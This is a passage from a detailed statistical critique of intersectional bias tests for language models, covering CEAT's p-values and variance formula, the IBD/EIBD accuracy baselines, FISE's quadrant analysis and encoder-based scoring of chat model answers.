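- with 1,000 draws, the standard error is 0.016, and the same CES gives z = 1.3 and p = 0.21.

The words, the groups and the model are the same in both cases.

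The published results fit this pattern. With 1,000 draws, GPT-2 scores 0.03 on I2 (p = 0.26) and 0.05 on I1 (p = 0.06). Both scores were significant with 10,000 draws. (The paper's text says that I3 and I4 lost significance, but its table shows I1 and I2 did.) Working backwards from these two p-values gives an S of about 0.84 for both tests, which is very large for a score that must lie between −2 and 2. Individual draws for GPT-2 must therefore often show a strong stereotype, and often a strong reverse stereotype, depending on the sentences.

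Guo and Caliskan suggest that when a result is near a significance threshold, researchers could add 500 draws at a time to get a more reliable answer. More draws give a more precise average, but they also eventually make almost any score significant. With an S of 0.5, a CES of 0.001 would pass the 5% threshold after about 960,000 draws. The number of draws is a setting in the program, and *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022), which used the official CEAT code for three gender tests, left it at the default of 10,000.

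In *Mind Your Bias*, Husse and Spitz reran CEAT on eight tests and five models. The only scores that weren't significant were BLOOM's two gender scores, which both rounded to 0.00. Even scores of 0.02 and 0.03 were significant. A CEAT p-value tests only whether the average over all possible draws of these particular words' sentences is exactly zero, and it almost never is.

The second run, which uses fixed sentences, shows how little of the variation in scores the standard error covers. Both versions use Reddit sentences, yet eight of the 56 combinations of test and model change sign between them, although Guo and Caliskan say that the scores vary little. On I1, GPT-2 goes from 0.02 to −0.19. If S is about 0.84 in both versions, that difference is roughly 18 standard errors. On one of the race tests, GPT-2 scores −0.19 with random sentences and 0.09 with fixed ones, and both results have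 p-values below 10⁻³⁰. A reader who saw only one version would be almost certain of the direction of the bias, but the two versions give opposite directions.

### The variance formula

The formula for the in-sample variance looks wrong too. The appendix defines Vᵢ as the square of the standard deviation in the denominator of d, which makes it the variance of the words' association scores. But a random-effects model needs the variance of d itself, meaning how much d would change if the researcher had sampled different words. The usual approximation for two groups of sizes n₁ and n₂ is

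V = (n₁ + n₂) / (n₁n₂) + d² / (2(n₁ + n₂))

This assumes the conventional effect size, which uses the standard deviation within the groups, but the conventional and WEAT versions of d are almost the same near zero. With 12 names per group and a d of zero, V is 0.167. If the association scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, the formula in the appendix gives a variance of 0.0025, which is 67 times smaller. The appendix formula also depends on the scale of the cosines, so dividing every association score by 10 would make its result 100 times smaller but leave d unchanged.

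The error has little effect on the result. In the example with three draws, lowering the in-sample variance from 0.04 to 0.0001 raises the between-sample variance from 0.12 to 0.1599. The total stays at 0.16, so the standard error is still 0.23. When Vᵢ has the same value V in every draw and V is no larger than S², the between-sample variance equals S² − V, so adding V back gives S². If Vᵢ varies between draws, the cancellation is only approximate. If V is larger than S², the standard error becomes √(V/N), which also shrinks as N grows. Correcting the formula would therefore not fix the p-values.

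The more serious problem is that the draws aren't independent the way clinical trials are. Each new trial enrols new patients, so the effect of an unusual group tends to average out over many trials, but every CEAT draw uses the same 24 names and the same attribute words. If the name Latisha has an odd association unrelated to race or gender, it affects all 10,000 draws, and averaging them doesn't remove it.

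Association scores vary partly because of lasting differences between names and partly because of which sentences are drawn. Let r be the share of the variation that comes from the names. With enough draws, the sentence part averages out, but extra draws don't reduce the name part, which leaves a standard error of roughly √(2r/n) for n names per group when d is near zero. If r is only 0.1 and there are 12 names per group, the standard error is about 0.13, or about 26 times the 0.005 in the earlier example.

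With that standard error, the 95% margin is about ±0.25. GPT's and GPT-2's scores on I1 (0.07 and 0.02) are well within it, so they can't be distinguished from zero. ELMo's 1.24 and BERT's 0.77 are far outside it, and would still be outside the margin of ±0.57 that results if r is 0.5. The large scores probably don't depend on the exact choice of names, although this calculation doesn't account for the choice of attribute words.

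That choice can matter a lot. When Husse and Spitz replicated the tests, GPT-2's score went from −0.19 to 0.48 on I1 and from −0.14 to 0.30 on I2. They attribute the change of sign to compound words such as "fried-chicken", which they used in full and Guo and Caliskan had shortened to "chicken". If that explanation is right, the wording of a few attributes moved GPT-2's I1 score by 0.67, when CEAT's standard error for it was probably about 0.01. BERT's scores also fell by almost half, from 0.98 to 0.54 on I1 and from 1.00 to 0.51 on I2, although Husse and Spitz describe all their results except the two for GPT-2 as only marginally different from the originals.

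### Is GPT-2 less biased, or just harder to measure?

Guo and Caliskan rank ELMo as the most biased model, followed by BERT, GPT and GPT-2. The control tests cast doubt on GPT-2's place in that ranking. These are the scores with random sentences:

| Control test | ELMo | BERT | GPT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers vs insects, pleasant vs unpleasant | 1.40 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.14 |
| Instruments vs weapons, pleasant vs unpleasant | 1.56 | 0.94 | 1.12 | −0.27 |

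GPT-2 barely passes the first test and fails the second, where weapons come out as more pleasant than musical instruments. Its score of 0.02 on I1 is therefore very weak evidence that it hasn't learned the stereotypes, and it may appear least biased only because its biases are the hardest to measure.

GPT does well on both controls, so its low scores on I1 to I4 are more credible. They could still be low because GPT represents rare names badly. Husse and Spitz found the same problem with the flower test in GPT-2 (0.10), and also in BLOOM (0.08). OPT, another open model from 2022, passed with 0.70.

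Guo and Caliskan suggest that the models rank this way because vectors in highly contextual models are almost overfitted to the sentence, which dilutes a word's general associations. They cite Kawin Ethayarajh's *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019), which measured how similar a word's vectors are across sentences. After an adjustment for anisotropy, this self-similarity was lowest in GPT-2, higher in BERT and highest in ELMo. CEAT's scores rise in the same order, while the spread between draws falls.

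The explanation is plausible, and the formula for d shows how it could work. Suppose two groups' mean association scores differ by 0.02. If the scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.01, d is 1.41. If differences between sentences raise that standard deviation to 0.10, d falls to 0.20, although the gap between the means is still 0.02. So two models could associate a group with a stereotype equally strongly on average and still get very different CEAT scores. Reporting the raw gaps next to the effect sizes would help separate the two possibilities.

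Dilution would weaken the control tests in the same way, so this explanation doesn't support the claim that GPT-2 is less biased. The claim also rests on very few models, and CEAT doesn't build the vectors the same way for all of them. For ELMo, Guo and Caliskan add up the vectors from all the layers, including an input layer that doesn't use context, but for the other three models they use only the top layer. ELMo's vectors therefore contain a static part, which would make its scores more stable and probably higher, whatever stereotypes the model had learned.

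The top layer is an especially bad choice for GPT-2. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* reports that any two words in this layer have an average cosine similarity close to 1, so a small quirk of the vectors can affect the score more than the meaning of the words does. This is a more plausible explanation for a negative score on the instrument test than a real tendency to associate weapons, rather than instruments, with pleasant words.

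At the time, researchers had no standard way to check whether contextual vectors captured meaning well enough for this kind of test. Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) point out this gap in *VAST* and propose an evaluation based on how pleasant words are. Running a similar evaluation on several layers first would have shown whether GPT-2's top layer was worth testing.

### What to resample instead

A better interval would account for variation in the names, the attribute words and the sentences. The bootstrap for the interaction contrast can already resample the names and attribute words. For CEAT, in each round, the bootstrap would also resample a few hundred sentences with replacement for each selected word, then compute the CEAT score or the raw gap between the groups.

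Using more sentences per word would make each result more precise, but the choice of words would still limit how narrow the interval could get. Narrowing it further would require more names and attributes. If many of a name's sentences come from the same discussion, they aren't independent either, so researchers should resample whole discussions.

An alternative is the hierarchical model from Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak, which produces a separate estimate for each target word and so keeps differences between words visible. In their data on religion, the attributes nearest to "muslim" tended to be stereotypes about Muslims, while those nearest to "priest" were ordinary descriptions of people. For CEAT's data, the model would need a third level for sentences within each word. It could then estimate r, the share used in the rough calculation above, so researchers would not have to guess it.

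None of this covers uncertainty from the model's training. If the training text contained few sentences with the name Latisha, the name's vectors might be unreliable in every Reddit comment. *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (Vallebueno, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem for GloVe. Its method, GloVe-V, estimates how uncertain each word's vector is from how well the vector reproduces the word's co-occurrence counts. Researchers can then draw many plausible versions of each vector and recompute the test each time. Rare words have much more uncertain vectors than common ones.

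The method doesn't work on contextual models, although Vallebueno and colleagues note that the same question applies to them. The closest equivalent would be training the same model several times on resampled text, which is too expensive for most bias researchers.

Their results also show why dropping rare names isn't a safe solution. In a set of twentieth-century American texts, more common Asian surnames were more closely associated with words for outsiders. The most common included "Mao", which mostly refers to one historical figure. A list of only common surnames would have exaggerated the bias against Asian surnames as a whole.

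GloVe-V also allows a direct test of whether one bias is larger than another, which Guo and Caliskan's ranking needed. On the same texts, the career and family test had a larger effect size than both the math and arts test and the science and arts test. The difference was significant for math and arts (p < 0.001) but not for science and arts (p = 0.11). Separate p-values for two biases can't establish which is larger. To show that a model's bias against Black women is stronger than its racial bias, a study would need to use the same attribute words in both tests, resample them together, and compute an interval for the difference between the two scores.

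## Finding traits tied only to the combined group

The tests described so far score words that a researcher chose in advance, so they can't find a stereotype the researcher didn't include. A search method starts from a larger pool of words and picks out the ones a model links to a combined group, such as Black women. The hard part is separating emergent traits, which are tied only to the combined group, from those that Black women share with Black men or with other women.

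### Asking people to list stereotypes

Guo and Caliskan evaluated their search against Ghavami and Peplau's 2013 survey. According to W. W. Norton's textbook chapter *2.2 Sexism and Stereotypes*, American undergraduates in the survey listed attributes for one of 17 groups, identified by ethnicity (Asian, Black, Latino, Middle Eastern or white), gender, or both. An attribute is emergent if people list it for the combination but for neither of its parts. For example, students described Middle Eastern women as quiet and family-oriented, but didn't list these attributes for Middle Eastern people in general.

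*Urban Middle School Students’ Stereotypes at the Intersection of Sexual Orientation, Ethnicity* (Ghavami and Peplau, 2017) summarises the earlier results for Black women. Students called women gentle, soft and emotional, and African Americans lazy, criminal and uneducated. They described African American women as assertive, loud and unfeminine, but not as soft, gentle, lazy or criminal. The summary presents the first three traits as unique to the combination, although "loud" is also on the survey's list for Black people in general.

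Of the 15 attributes that students listed most often for Black men, 12 were also in the top 15 for Black people. For Black women, the number was five. The lists that Guo and Caliskan reprint for six groups show a similar imbalance:

| Group | Traits on its list | Emergent traits |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 14 | 9 |
| Mexican American women | 13 | 6 |
| Mexican American men | 15 | 4 |
| Black men | 13 | 3 |
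| White men | 15 | 3 |
| White women | 14 | 1 |

The only emergent trait for white women is "ditsy". Every other trait listed for them also appears under women or white people, as one would expect if students pictured white women when asked about "women".

The label "emergent" can be misleading because it depends on what people didn't say. "Darkskinned" counts as emergent for both Black women and Black men because it isn't on the list for Black people. Students probably thought it too obvious to mention.

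Whether identities interact also depends on the trait being judged. In the 2017 study, 1,757 heterosexual middle-school students rated invented social media profiles of their peers. Ethnicity affected how intelligent they thought a peer was, and sexual orientation affected how typical a boy or girl the peer seemed. For aggression, gender, ethnicity and sexual orientation affected ratings both separately and in combination. A search limited to a few traits could easily miss the one where identities interact.

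### Two filters for a list of words

Guo and Caliskan's first method, Intersectional Bias Detection (IBD), looks for words tied to a composite group. Their second, Emergent Intersectional Bias Detection (EIBD), then removes the words also tied to one of the group's parts. Both use GloVe vectors and represent each of six race-by-gender groups with 12 first names.

The score for a word w compares two groups of names, A and B:

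score(w, A, B) = [mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B] / standard deviation of cos(w, x) over all names in A and B

This is the WEAT effect size with the roles swapped, so that one trait word faces two sets of names. With equal-sized groups it also lies between −2 and 2. For Black women, the procedure is:

1. Score each candidate word for Black women against each of the other five groups.
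2. Keep the word if at least one of these scores is above a threshold. This gives the IBD list.
3. Score each word on that list for women against men, and for Black people against each other racial group.
4. Remove the word if any of these scores is above the threshold. The remaining words form the EIBD list.

The word "confident", which is emergent for Black women in the survey, shows how this works. Suppose its average cosine is 0.20 with Black women's names and 0.10 with those of every other group, and that the cosines within each group have a standard deviation of 0.05. Suppose "athletic", which the survey ties to Black people in general, averages 0.20 with the names of both Black women and Black men and 0.10 with the rest. If the lists for women and for Black people simply pool the names of their subgroups, these invented figures give the following scores:

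| Comparison | "confident" | "athletic" |
|---|---|---|
| Black women vs white men | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Black women vs Black men | 1.41 | 0 |
| Women vs men | 0.53 | 0 |
| Black people vs white people | 0.76 | 1.41 |

With a threshold of 1, both words pass the first filter. The second filter removes "athletic" because of its score for Black people and keeps "confident".

With a threshold of 0.7, however, the second filter would remove "confident" too. Half of the names for Black people are Black women's names, so a trait tied only to Black women still scores 0.76 for Black people as a group. The threshold has to be high enough to keep such traits but low enough to remove those that are really associated with a constituent group.

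The first filter is also very permissive, because a word passes if the group's names are sufficiently closer to it than one other group's names are. "Feminine" would likely pass for Black women when their names are compared with white men's, yet students in the survey described Black women as unfeminine.

### The accuracies in proportion

Guo and Caliskan tested both methods on 98 words. They report that IBD was 81.6% accurate for Black women and 82.7% for Mexican American women, while EIBD was 84.7% and 65.3% accurate. The "random" rates they compare these with (14.3%, 13.3%, 9.2% and 6.1%) are just the share of the 98 words that belong to each group, which is the accuracy of labeling every word as belonging to the group.Quoting such low rates for comparison makes the results look impressive.

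Answering "no" to every word does much better. Only 14 of the 98 words belong to Black women, so this rule would be right 84 times out of 98, or 85.7% of the time. It beats the published method in all four tasks:

| Task | Words to find | Reported accuracy | Always "no" | False positive rate | Flagged words that are right, at best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBD, Black women | 14 | 81.6% | 85.7% | 5–21% | 44% |
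| IBD, Mexican American women | 13 | 82.7% | 86.7% | 5–20% | 43% |
| EIBD, Black women | 9 | 84.7% | 90.8% | 7–17% | 38% |
| EIBD, Mexican American women | 6 | 65.3% | 93.9% | 30–37% | 15% |

Because most of the words are negatives, a method that always answers "no" can have high accuracy without finding any stereotypes. Two other figures are more informative. The true positive rate is the share of the group's words that the method finds, and the false positive rate is the share of the other words that it wrongly flags. Both are zero for a method that always answers "no". A useful method needs a true positive rate well above its false positive rate.

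Guo and Caliskan plot the two rates for every threshold but give only the accuracies in the text. The last two columns of the table show what those accuracies imply. EIBD made 34 errors for Mexican American women. At most six were missed stereotypes, so at least 28 were false positives, out of 92 possible. Even if EIBD found all six stereotypes, it flagged 40 words, 34 of them wrongly.

The other three results could be reasonably good. If IBD found all 14 of Black women's words, its 18 errors were all false positives, a false positive rate of 21%. A researcher could check the 32 flagged words by hand and discard the mistakes. But accuracy would be the same if IBD found only seven of the words and wrongly flagged 11 others, which would be much less useful.

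Several features of the evaluation make the results look better than they would be on new words. Guo and Caliskan chose each threshold to maximise the gap between the two rates on the same 98 words they used to measure accuracy. They describe the methods as unsupervised at one point, but choosing a threshold this way requires knowing the right answers. The 98 words also include 25 insect names, such as "gnat" and "weevil", which should be easy to reject as stereotypes. If EIBD rejected all 25 for Mexican American women, its accuracy on the other 73 words was only 53%.

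Searching a full vocabulary would be harder still. With a false positive rate of 5%, a search of GloVe's 2.2 million tokens would wrongly flag about 110,000 words. Guo and Caliskan acknowledge that people would have to judge the results to evaluate such a search.

Some of the false positives may reflect real associations in the model, because the answer key records what American students said, whereas the vectors reflect text from the web. If GloVe links Black women's names to a word that students didn't list, flagging it would be correct, but this evaluation would count it as an error. Similarly, if students listed a word that GloVe doesn't link to those names, the evaluation would count it as a miss even though EIBD was correct to leave it out.

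### An error in the printed formula

The appendix of the paper defines the EIBD list with a formula that doesn't match the description in the main text. Let W be the IBD list, and let W₁, W₂ and so on be the words on it that are tied to a single component in each comparison. The formula is:

EIBD list = (W − W₁) ∪ (W − W₂) ∪ …

The union keeps a word if any of the subtractions leaves it in. "Athletic" is tied to Black people but not to women, so it stays on the list because the gender subtraction doesn't remove it. The union excludes a word only if it is tied to a single component in every comparison.

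In fact, the formula removes nothing at all. The appendix compares each component with every subgroup of its category, including itself, so one comparison is Black people against Black people. Every word scores zero there, and the corresponding list is empty. Subtracting an empty list from W leaves W, and the union then restores every word that the other subtractions removed. The formula that matches the prose is

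EIBD list = W − (W₁ ∪ W₂ ∪ …)

which removes a word if it is tied to any single component.

The appendix also says that EIBD uses the same threshold as IBD, but this can't be true of the reported results for Mexican American women. With a shared threshold, EIBD could only remove words from the IBD list. IBD made 17 errors, so its list held at most 17 words that weren't stereotypes of the group, plus at most seven stereotypes that weren't emergent. EIBD could then have had no more than 24 false positives, but its accuracy implies at least 28. Guo and Caliskan probably tuned a separate threshold for each task, as their account of the four curves suggests. Anyone reimplementing the method should follow the prose description of the removal step and choose the thresholds on separate words.

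### Placing traits on two axes

Charlesworth, Ghate and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings*, take a different approach called Flexible Intersectional Stereotype Extraction (FISE). It doesn't need names, so it can cover dimensions such as class that names signal poorly. It also works on static vectors, which researchers can train cheaply on text from a particular country or period. For race and gender, the steps are:

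1. Choose a list of traits or occupations, and a list of words for each group, such as "woman" and "girl" for women.
2. Compute each trait's average cosine with the words for each group.
3. Subtract to get a position on each dimension. A trait's gender score is its average cosine with words for men minus its average cosine with words for women.
4. Plot the trait with gender on one axis and race on the other.
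5. Count the traits in each quadrant and compare their qualities, such as how positive they are.

A trait that is closer to words for women than to words for men, and closer to words for Black people than to words for white people, is in the Black women quadrant.

To validate the method, Charlesworth and colleagues placed 143 occupations in the quadrants and compared the results with US labour statistics. They counted an occupation as "rich" if its earnings were above the median. In GloVe, 59% of occupations fell in the white men quadrant, compared with 48% in the labour statistics. The white women quadrant had 20% in GloVe and 37% in the statistics, and the Black women quadrant had 9% and 5%.

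GloVe's distribution of occupations differs significantly from the real one in a chi-squared test using the actual 143 occupations (χ² ≈ 10.8, p ≈ 0.013), mainly because GloVe puts too few occupations in the white women quadrant. Charlesworth and colleagues conclude that the difference isn't significant (χ² = 7.53, p = 0.06), but their statistic matches the result of treating the percentages as counts out of 100.

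A second check measured how often FISE placed occupations in the correct quadrant. The published analysis of this check is too harsh. It reports that the hit rates were no better than chance, but the test statistics imply a chance level of 50%, which would suit two categories rather than four. The following table shows two better baselines, which I calculated from the published shares of each quadrant. The first is the agreement expected if FISE's placements were unrelated to the real data, and the second is the hit rate from always choosing the most common real quadrant.

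| Dimensions | FISE hit rate | Unrelated placements | Most common quadrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and race | 57% | 37% | 48% |
| Gender and class | 47% | 27% | 33% |
| Race and class | 51% | 37% | 53% |

FISE clearly does better than unrelated placements on all three pairs of dimensions. It also beats the most common quadrant on the two pairs that include gender, but not on race and class.

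Charlesworth and colleagues then kept only occupations with a clear real-world pattern, such as those with under 30% or over 70% women. The hit rate rose to about 70% for all three pairs. Judging by the test statistics, this left about 42, 33 and 27 of the 143 occupations, so the higher rate applies to only a minority of them.

### What the trait map shows

No official record shows which groups are honest or lazy, so the trait results can't be checked in a comparable way. Charlesworth and colleagues used the 50 most positive and 50 most negative adjectives from a longer list. The table shows the percentage of traits in each race-by-gender quadrant for four sets of vectors. FastText is another static method, and the BERT column shows results from one of three ways of extracting the vectors.

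| Quadrant | GloVe, web | GloVe, Wikipedia | fastText, Wikipedia | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 59 | 46 | 40 | 26 |
| White women | 30 | 21 | 24 | 61 |
| Black men | 6 | 10 | 15 | 7 |
| Black women | 5 | 23 | 21 | 6 |

The paper's headline result, 59% for white men and 5% for Black women, comes from the first column. White men have the largest share in all three static models, but Black women's share is over four times as large in the two models trained on Wikipedia as in the first column.

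The headline result also contains little information about how race and gender combine. In the web-trained GloVe, 89% of traits lean white and 65% lean male. If the two leanings were unrelated, 58% of traits would fall in the white men quadrant and 4% in the Black women quadrant, which almost exactly matches the published figures. A general offset could produce this pattern. If the words for white people happened to be slightly closer to adjectives of every kind, most traits would lean white whatever the stereotypes were.

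The same calculation casts doubt on an explanation for the BERT results. Charlesworth and colleagues suggest that white women and rich women attract more traits in BERT because the model treats a powerful group paired with a less powerful one as unusual. But in the BERT column, 87% of traits lean white and 67% lean female, so the predicted share for white women is 58% even if the combination has no effect of its own, close to the measured 61%. For rich women, the predicted share is 40% and the measured share is 38%.

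Charlesworth and colleagues standardised the scores to remove the general offsets before comparing the traits' qualities. After standardisation, class mattered most. In the web-trained GloVe, 78% of the traits in the white rich quadrant were positive, compared with 69% for Black rich, 26% for white poor and 21% for Black poor. Warmth, competence and dominance followed almost the same pattern, which Charlesworth and colleagues interpret as a "halo" around powerful groups.

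Two features of the word lists could produce much of that halo. First, words such as "poor" and "needy" are negative in themselves, like "destitute" in the 12-dimension test. Second, the traits come from the two extremes of a positivity scale, so nearly all the positive ones are also warm and competent. In every quadrant, the shares of positive, warm and competent traits are within six percentage points of one another, so they amount to nearly the same result. Surveys tend to find a more mixed stereotype of the rich as competent but cold.

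### Why FISE can't isolate an emergent trait

With static vectors, FISE scores each trait separately against words for Black people and words for women, and never uses a representation of Black women. Its Black women quadrant therefore holds traits associated with both groups, which are the traits EIBD is designed to remove.

The BERT version seems more promising, because its sentences state all the identities together, as in "This is a rich Black woman". But FISE then averages over the other identities to get each trait's position on one dimension, and this hides the interaction. Consider two traits with these invented cosines:

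| | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Race score | Gender score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent trait | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.04 towards Black | 0.04 towards women |
| Additive trait | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.04 towards Black | 0.04 towards women |

Both traits fall on the same point, although the first is tied only to Black women and the second combines a link to Black people with a link to women. The interaction contrast is 0.08 for the first trait and zero for the second, so it distinguishes them. Researchers who use the BERT version already have the four cosines needed to compute it before the averaging step.

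Charlesworth and colleagues acknowledge that crossing two independently built axes may be inappropriate if intersectionality is not additive, and they leave emergent traits to future research. They also argue that FISE is a sufficient approximation because the static and contextual versions gave broadly similar results. That agreement is weak evidence, since both versions discard interactions. In an earlier conference poster, *At the Crossroads of Social Groups* (2023), Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues had made the stronger claim that a formula for static vectors demonstrated "intersectional emergence".

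### Searching over groups and planting known answers

Ma, Chiang and colleagues, in *Intersectional Stereotypes in Large Language Models*, used ChatGPT to help build a dataset of stereotypes about composite groups, which they then validated manually. This is quicker than a survey and can cover more groups, but manual checks are better at removing ChatGPT's bad suggestions than at noticing stereotypes it missed.

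Work from 2026 searches over groups instead of words and uses written answers instead of vectors. Such a search needs an additive baseline, because a group can be very distinctive without having an emergent trait. In the US opinion data from Rennard and Xypolopoulos, real people's answers were close to additive, yet the squared distance from the population average was 2.5 times as large for groups defined by three identities as for groups defined by one. These data don't contradict the 2013 survey, because they concern people's own opinions, not stereotypes about them.

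Rahul and colleagues screened chat models' answers to 82 questionnaire items about each invented persona, using their test against the additive prediction. Gender identity combined with sexual orientation produced the largest interactions in every model. A follow-up that changed only the identities within a persona confirmed this and also found an interaction between caste and class in 12 of 13 open models. When the researchers reworded the prompt, the location of the interactions was stable but their direction was not. The screen is therefore more reliable for suggesting where to look for an emergent stereotype than for describing one.

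Rahul and colleagues also evaluated their search using a method that would suit EIBD. They added interactions of known size to data that had none and counted how many each method recovered. Their screen found 84% of them, and 72% of the combinations it flagged were correct. The usual "worse than each part" criterion found 32%, even with an improved significance test.

An embedding study could run the same check by moving the vectors of Black women's names slightly towards a word with no known stereotype, such as "punctual". If EIBD works, it should flag "punctual" after the change but not before. Repeating this with many words and several sizes of shift would measure true positive rates without relying on a student survey, and show how strong an emergent association must be for EIBD to detect it.

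## Scoring chat models through the text they write

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* that researchers may be unable to run existing embedding tests on proprietary chat models, because the models' vectors can be inaccessible. Some researchers get around this by embedding the models' answers with a second model, the encoder. *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models* (2024), for example, used the open encoder SBERT partly because ChatGPT's vectors aren't open. The resulting scores can reflect the encoder's associations as well as the chat model's choice of words.

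### Ways to score an answer

*Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (Kumar, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) measures gender stereotypes in 23,400 short texts, such as lesson plans and letters. Six models wrote the texts in the role of Indian professionals with assigned genders and personalities. Kumar and colleagues put about 200 stereotypically male words and about 200 stereotypically female ones into short sentences, then averaged each group's sentence vectors to get a male and a female reference point. A sentence's score is its cosine similarity to the male point minus its similarity to the female point, and a text's score is that of its most extreme sentence. Manipulative or psychopathic personalities shifted the scores towards male stereotypes, relative to texts with no assigned personality. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the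 results depend on the encoder and the word lists.

Other measures need no stereotype words. *Unmasking Implicit Bias* (Tan and Lee, 2025) embedded a model's answers with and without identities in the prompt, and measured the change as one minus the cosine between them. This distance has no direction, so it can show that a model answers differently as a Buddhist but not whether the answer is more stereotyped. In Gemma-2, Buddhist and migrant-worker personas both changed the answers a lot, but only the Buddhist answers were rated better. *CoMPosT* (2023) trained a classifier to tell a persona's answers from default ones by their vectors. High accuracy shows that the answers differ, and *CoMPosT* uses a separate measure to check whether the persona is exaggerated.

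A researcher can also avoid a ready-made encoder by training static vectors on the chat model's own output. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) trained 50-dimensional Word2Vec vectors separately on each model's text, so every association in them came from that text. This method needs a lot of text. The study kept even words that appeared only once, and a vector trained on one occurrence is mostly noise. The problem would be worst for composite groups, because even a large set of answers may contain few mentions of elderly rural women, for example.

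### What the encoder adds

*What is in a name?* shows how much a small change in a text can affect an encoder's output. The researchers made 20 versions of each film plot, changing only the names of people and countries. If those names had no effect, the embeddings of any two versions of a plot would have a cosine of 1. Across 14 encoders, the average cosine ranged from 0.68 to 0.89.

Encoders also differ in their usual range of cosines. Yadav (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, compared men's and women's biographies within the same profession. The average cosine was 0.38 with the encoder LaBSE and 0.78 with E5, a difference that Yadav attributes largely to the geometry of the two vector spaces. Further training lowered E5's average to 0.60, which looked like an increase in gender bias. But when Yadav first centred the vectors or removed their dominant directions, the change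 was unstable and sometimes reversed.

Effect sizes depend on the encoder even when they are standardised. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, the same 40 job descriptions produced a d of 1.01 with Gemma-embedding and 1.45 with Qwen3-embedding. The association had the same direction with both encoders, but reporting only one result would make the measurement seem more precise than it was.

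Using a chat model as the judge has similar risks. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models as annotators. Eighteen of them rated texts more aggressive when the names were typical of Black people. All 19 rated the same sentence less professional in African American Vernacular English than in Standard American English.

### Six classes and five chat models

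In *Invisible Influences*, Arimanda, Muthiah and two co-authors used outside encoders to study composite groups. They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, LLaMA-4, Claude 4.0 Sonnet and Gemma-3n E4B, which their developers have since replaced. The prompts covered six "classes", most of which combine two identities with an area of life, such as Class + Age + Career-Wealth. Each class had 20 prompts, based on a template question about what factors influence a group's outcomes in that area.

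Arimanda and Muthiah scored the answers with three tests. For CEAT they used vectors from BERT, for I-WEAT static Word2Vec vectors, and for I-SEAT sentence vectors from the Universal Sentence Encoder. (Their software list and their account of the corpus name RoBERTa instead, so it isn't certain which encoder produced which score.) These are the CEAT scores:

| Class | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | LLaMA-4 | Claude 4.0 Sonnet | Gemma-3n |
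|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race + Region + Tech-Ethics | 0.223 | −0.148 | 0.332 | 0.103 | 0.162 |
| Gender + Race + Public-Health | −0.502 | −0.245 | 0.389 | 0.346 | −0.220 |
| Class + Age + Career-Wealth | −0.256 | −0.103 | 0.121 | −0.342 | −0.081 |
| Disability + Region + Education-Access | 0.411 | −0.218 | 0.452 | −0.345 | 0.312 |
| Appearance + Gender + Ethnicity | 0.211 | −0.207 | −0.245 | 0.347 | 0.094 |
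| Culture/Tradition + Age + Workplace | 0.201 | 0.056 | 0.256 | −0.104 | 0.019 |

The largest score in either direction is GPT-4o's −0.502 on Gender + Race + Public-Health. The other two tests gave −0.494 and −0.451 for the same answers.

The answers may not all have come from the named models under the stated settings. Arimanda and Muthiah used GPT-4o through Perplexity Pro, a commercial search service that may add its own instructions or search results. They also refer to "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" in their conclusion but to Claude 4.0 in the rest of the paper.

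### The sign changes within the paper

In the introduction, positive scores mean stereotypical answers and negative scores mean anti-stereotypical ones. The methods and results sections reverse this rule. LLaMA-4's score of 0.452 on disability and education is therefore an example of stereotyping in the introduction but of strong resistance to stereotypes in the results. The reading of GPT-4o's −0.502 changes from anti-stereotypical to stereotypical.

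The choice of rule affects the comparison between models as well as the labels. On Gender + Race + Public-Health, GPT-4o is the most stereotyped of the five models under one rule and the least stereotyped under the other. A reader could use the word lists to work out which rule is correct, because the order of the target and attribute sets determines the sign, but the paper doesn't include the full lists.

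The thresholds are also confusing. Arimanda and Muthiah cite Cohen's conventions, under which 0.2 is only a small effect, but they treat scores of at least 0.2 as meaningful and those below 0.16 as "moderate". It isn't clear that these normalised scores are standardised gaps, as Cohen's conventions require.

### What each test compared

A label such as Class + Age + Career-Wealth gives the dimensions but not the two groups being compared. The test might have compared older working-class people with younger working-class people, or with younger rich people, and the same score would mean something different in each case. Arimanda and Muthiah give only a few examples of identities, such as "elderly immigrant", and of attributes, such as leadership. Without the full lists of both, nobody else can reproduce or interpret the scores.

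The scores also can't show whether identities interact. Testing that would require scores for the component groups, such as older people and working-class people in general, and a prediction of the combined score that assumes their effects add. The paper gives no significance tests or confidence intervals, so it's hard to tell whether Gemma-3n's score of 0.094 on appearance differs from zero.

Here, "CEAT" means a comparison of contextual vectors from the models' answers. The scores aren't comparable with Guo and Caliskan's CEAT scores, which pool effect sizes over thousands of random draws of sentences.

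The paper doesn't explain how a chat model's answers affect its I-WEAT score. A static Word2Vec vector for "leader" is the same whatever the model writes, so if the word lists and vectors were fixed, all five models would get identical scores. On Gender + Race + Public-Health, however, the scores range from −0.494 to 0.390, so the answers must have affected the calculation. They may have supplied the words for the target or attribute sets. Training new vectors on each model's answers would also produce differences, but five answers to each of the 120 prompts, at no more than 512 tokens each, would total only about 300,000 tokens at most. The GloVe vectors that Caliskan and colleagues tested were trained on 840 billion.

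Even with complete word lists, the prompts would make the scores hard to interpret. A question about what influences older working-class people's careers can lead a model to discuss discrimination. An answer that criticises employers for overlooking older working-class applicants will mention those applicants close to words about exclusion. Cosine similarity can't reliably distinguish such an answer from one that agrees with the employers.

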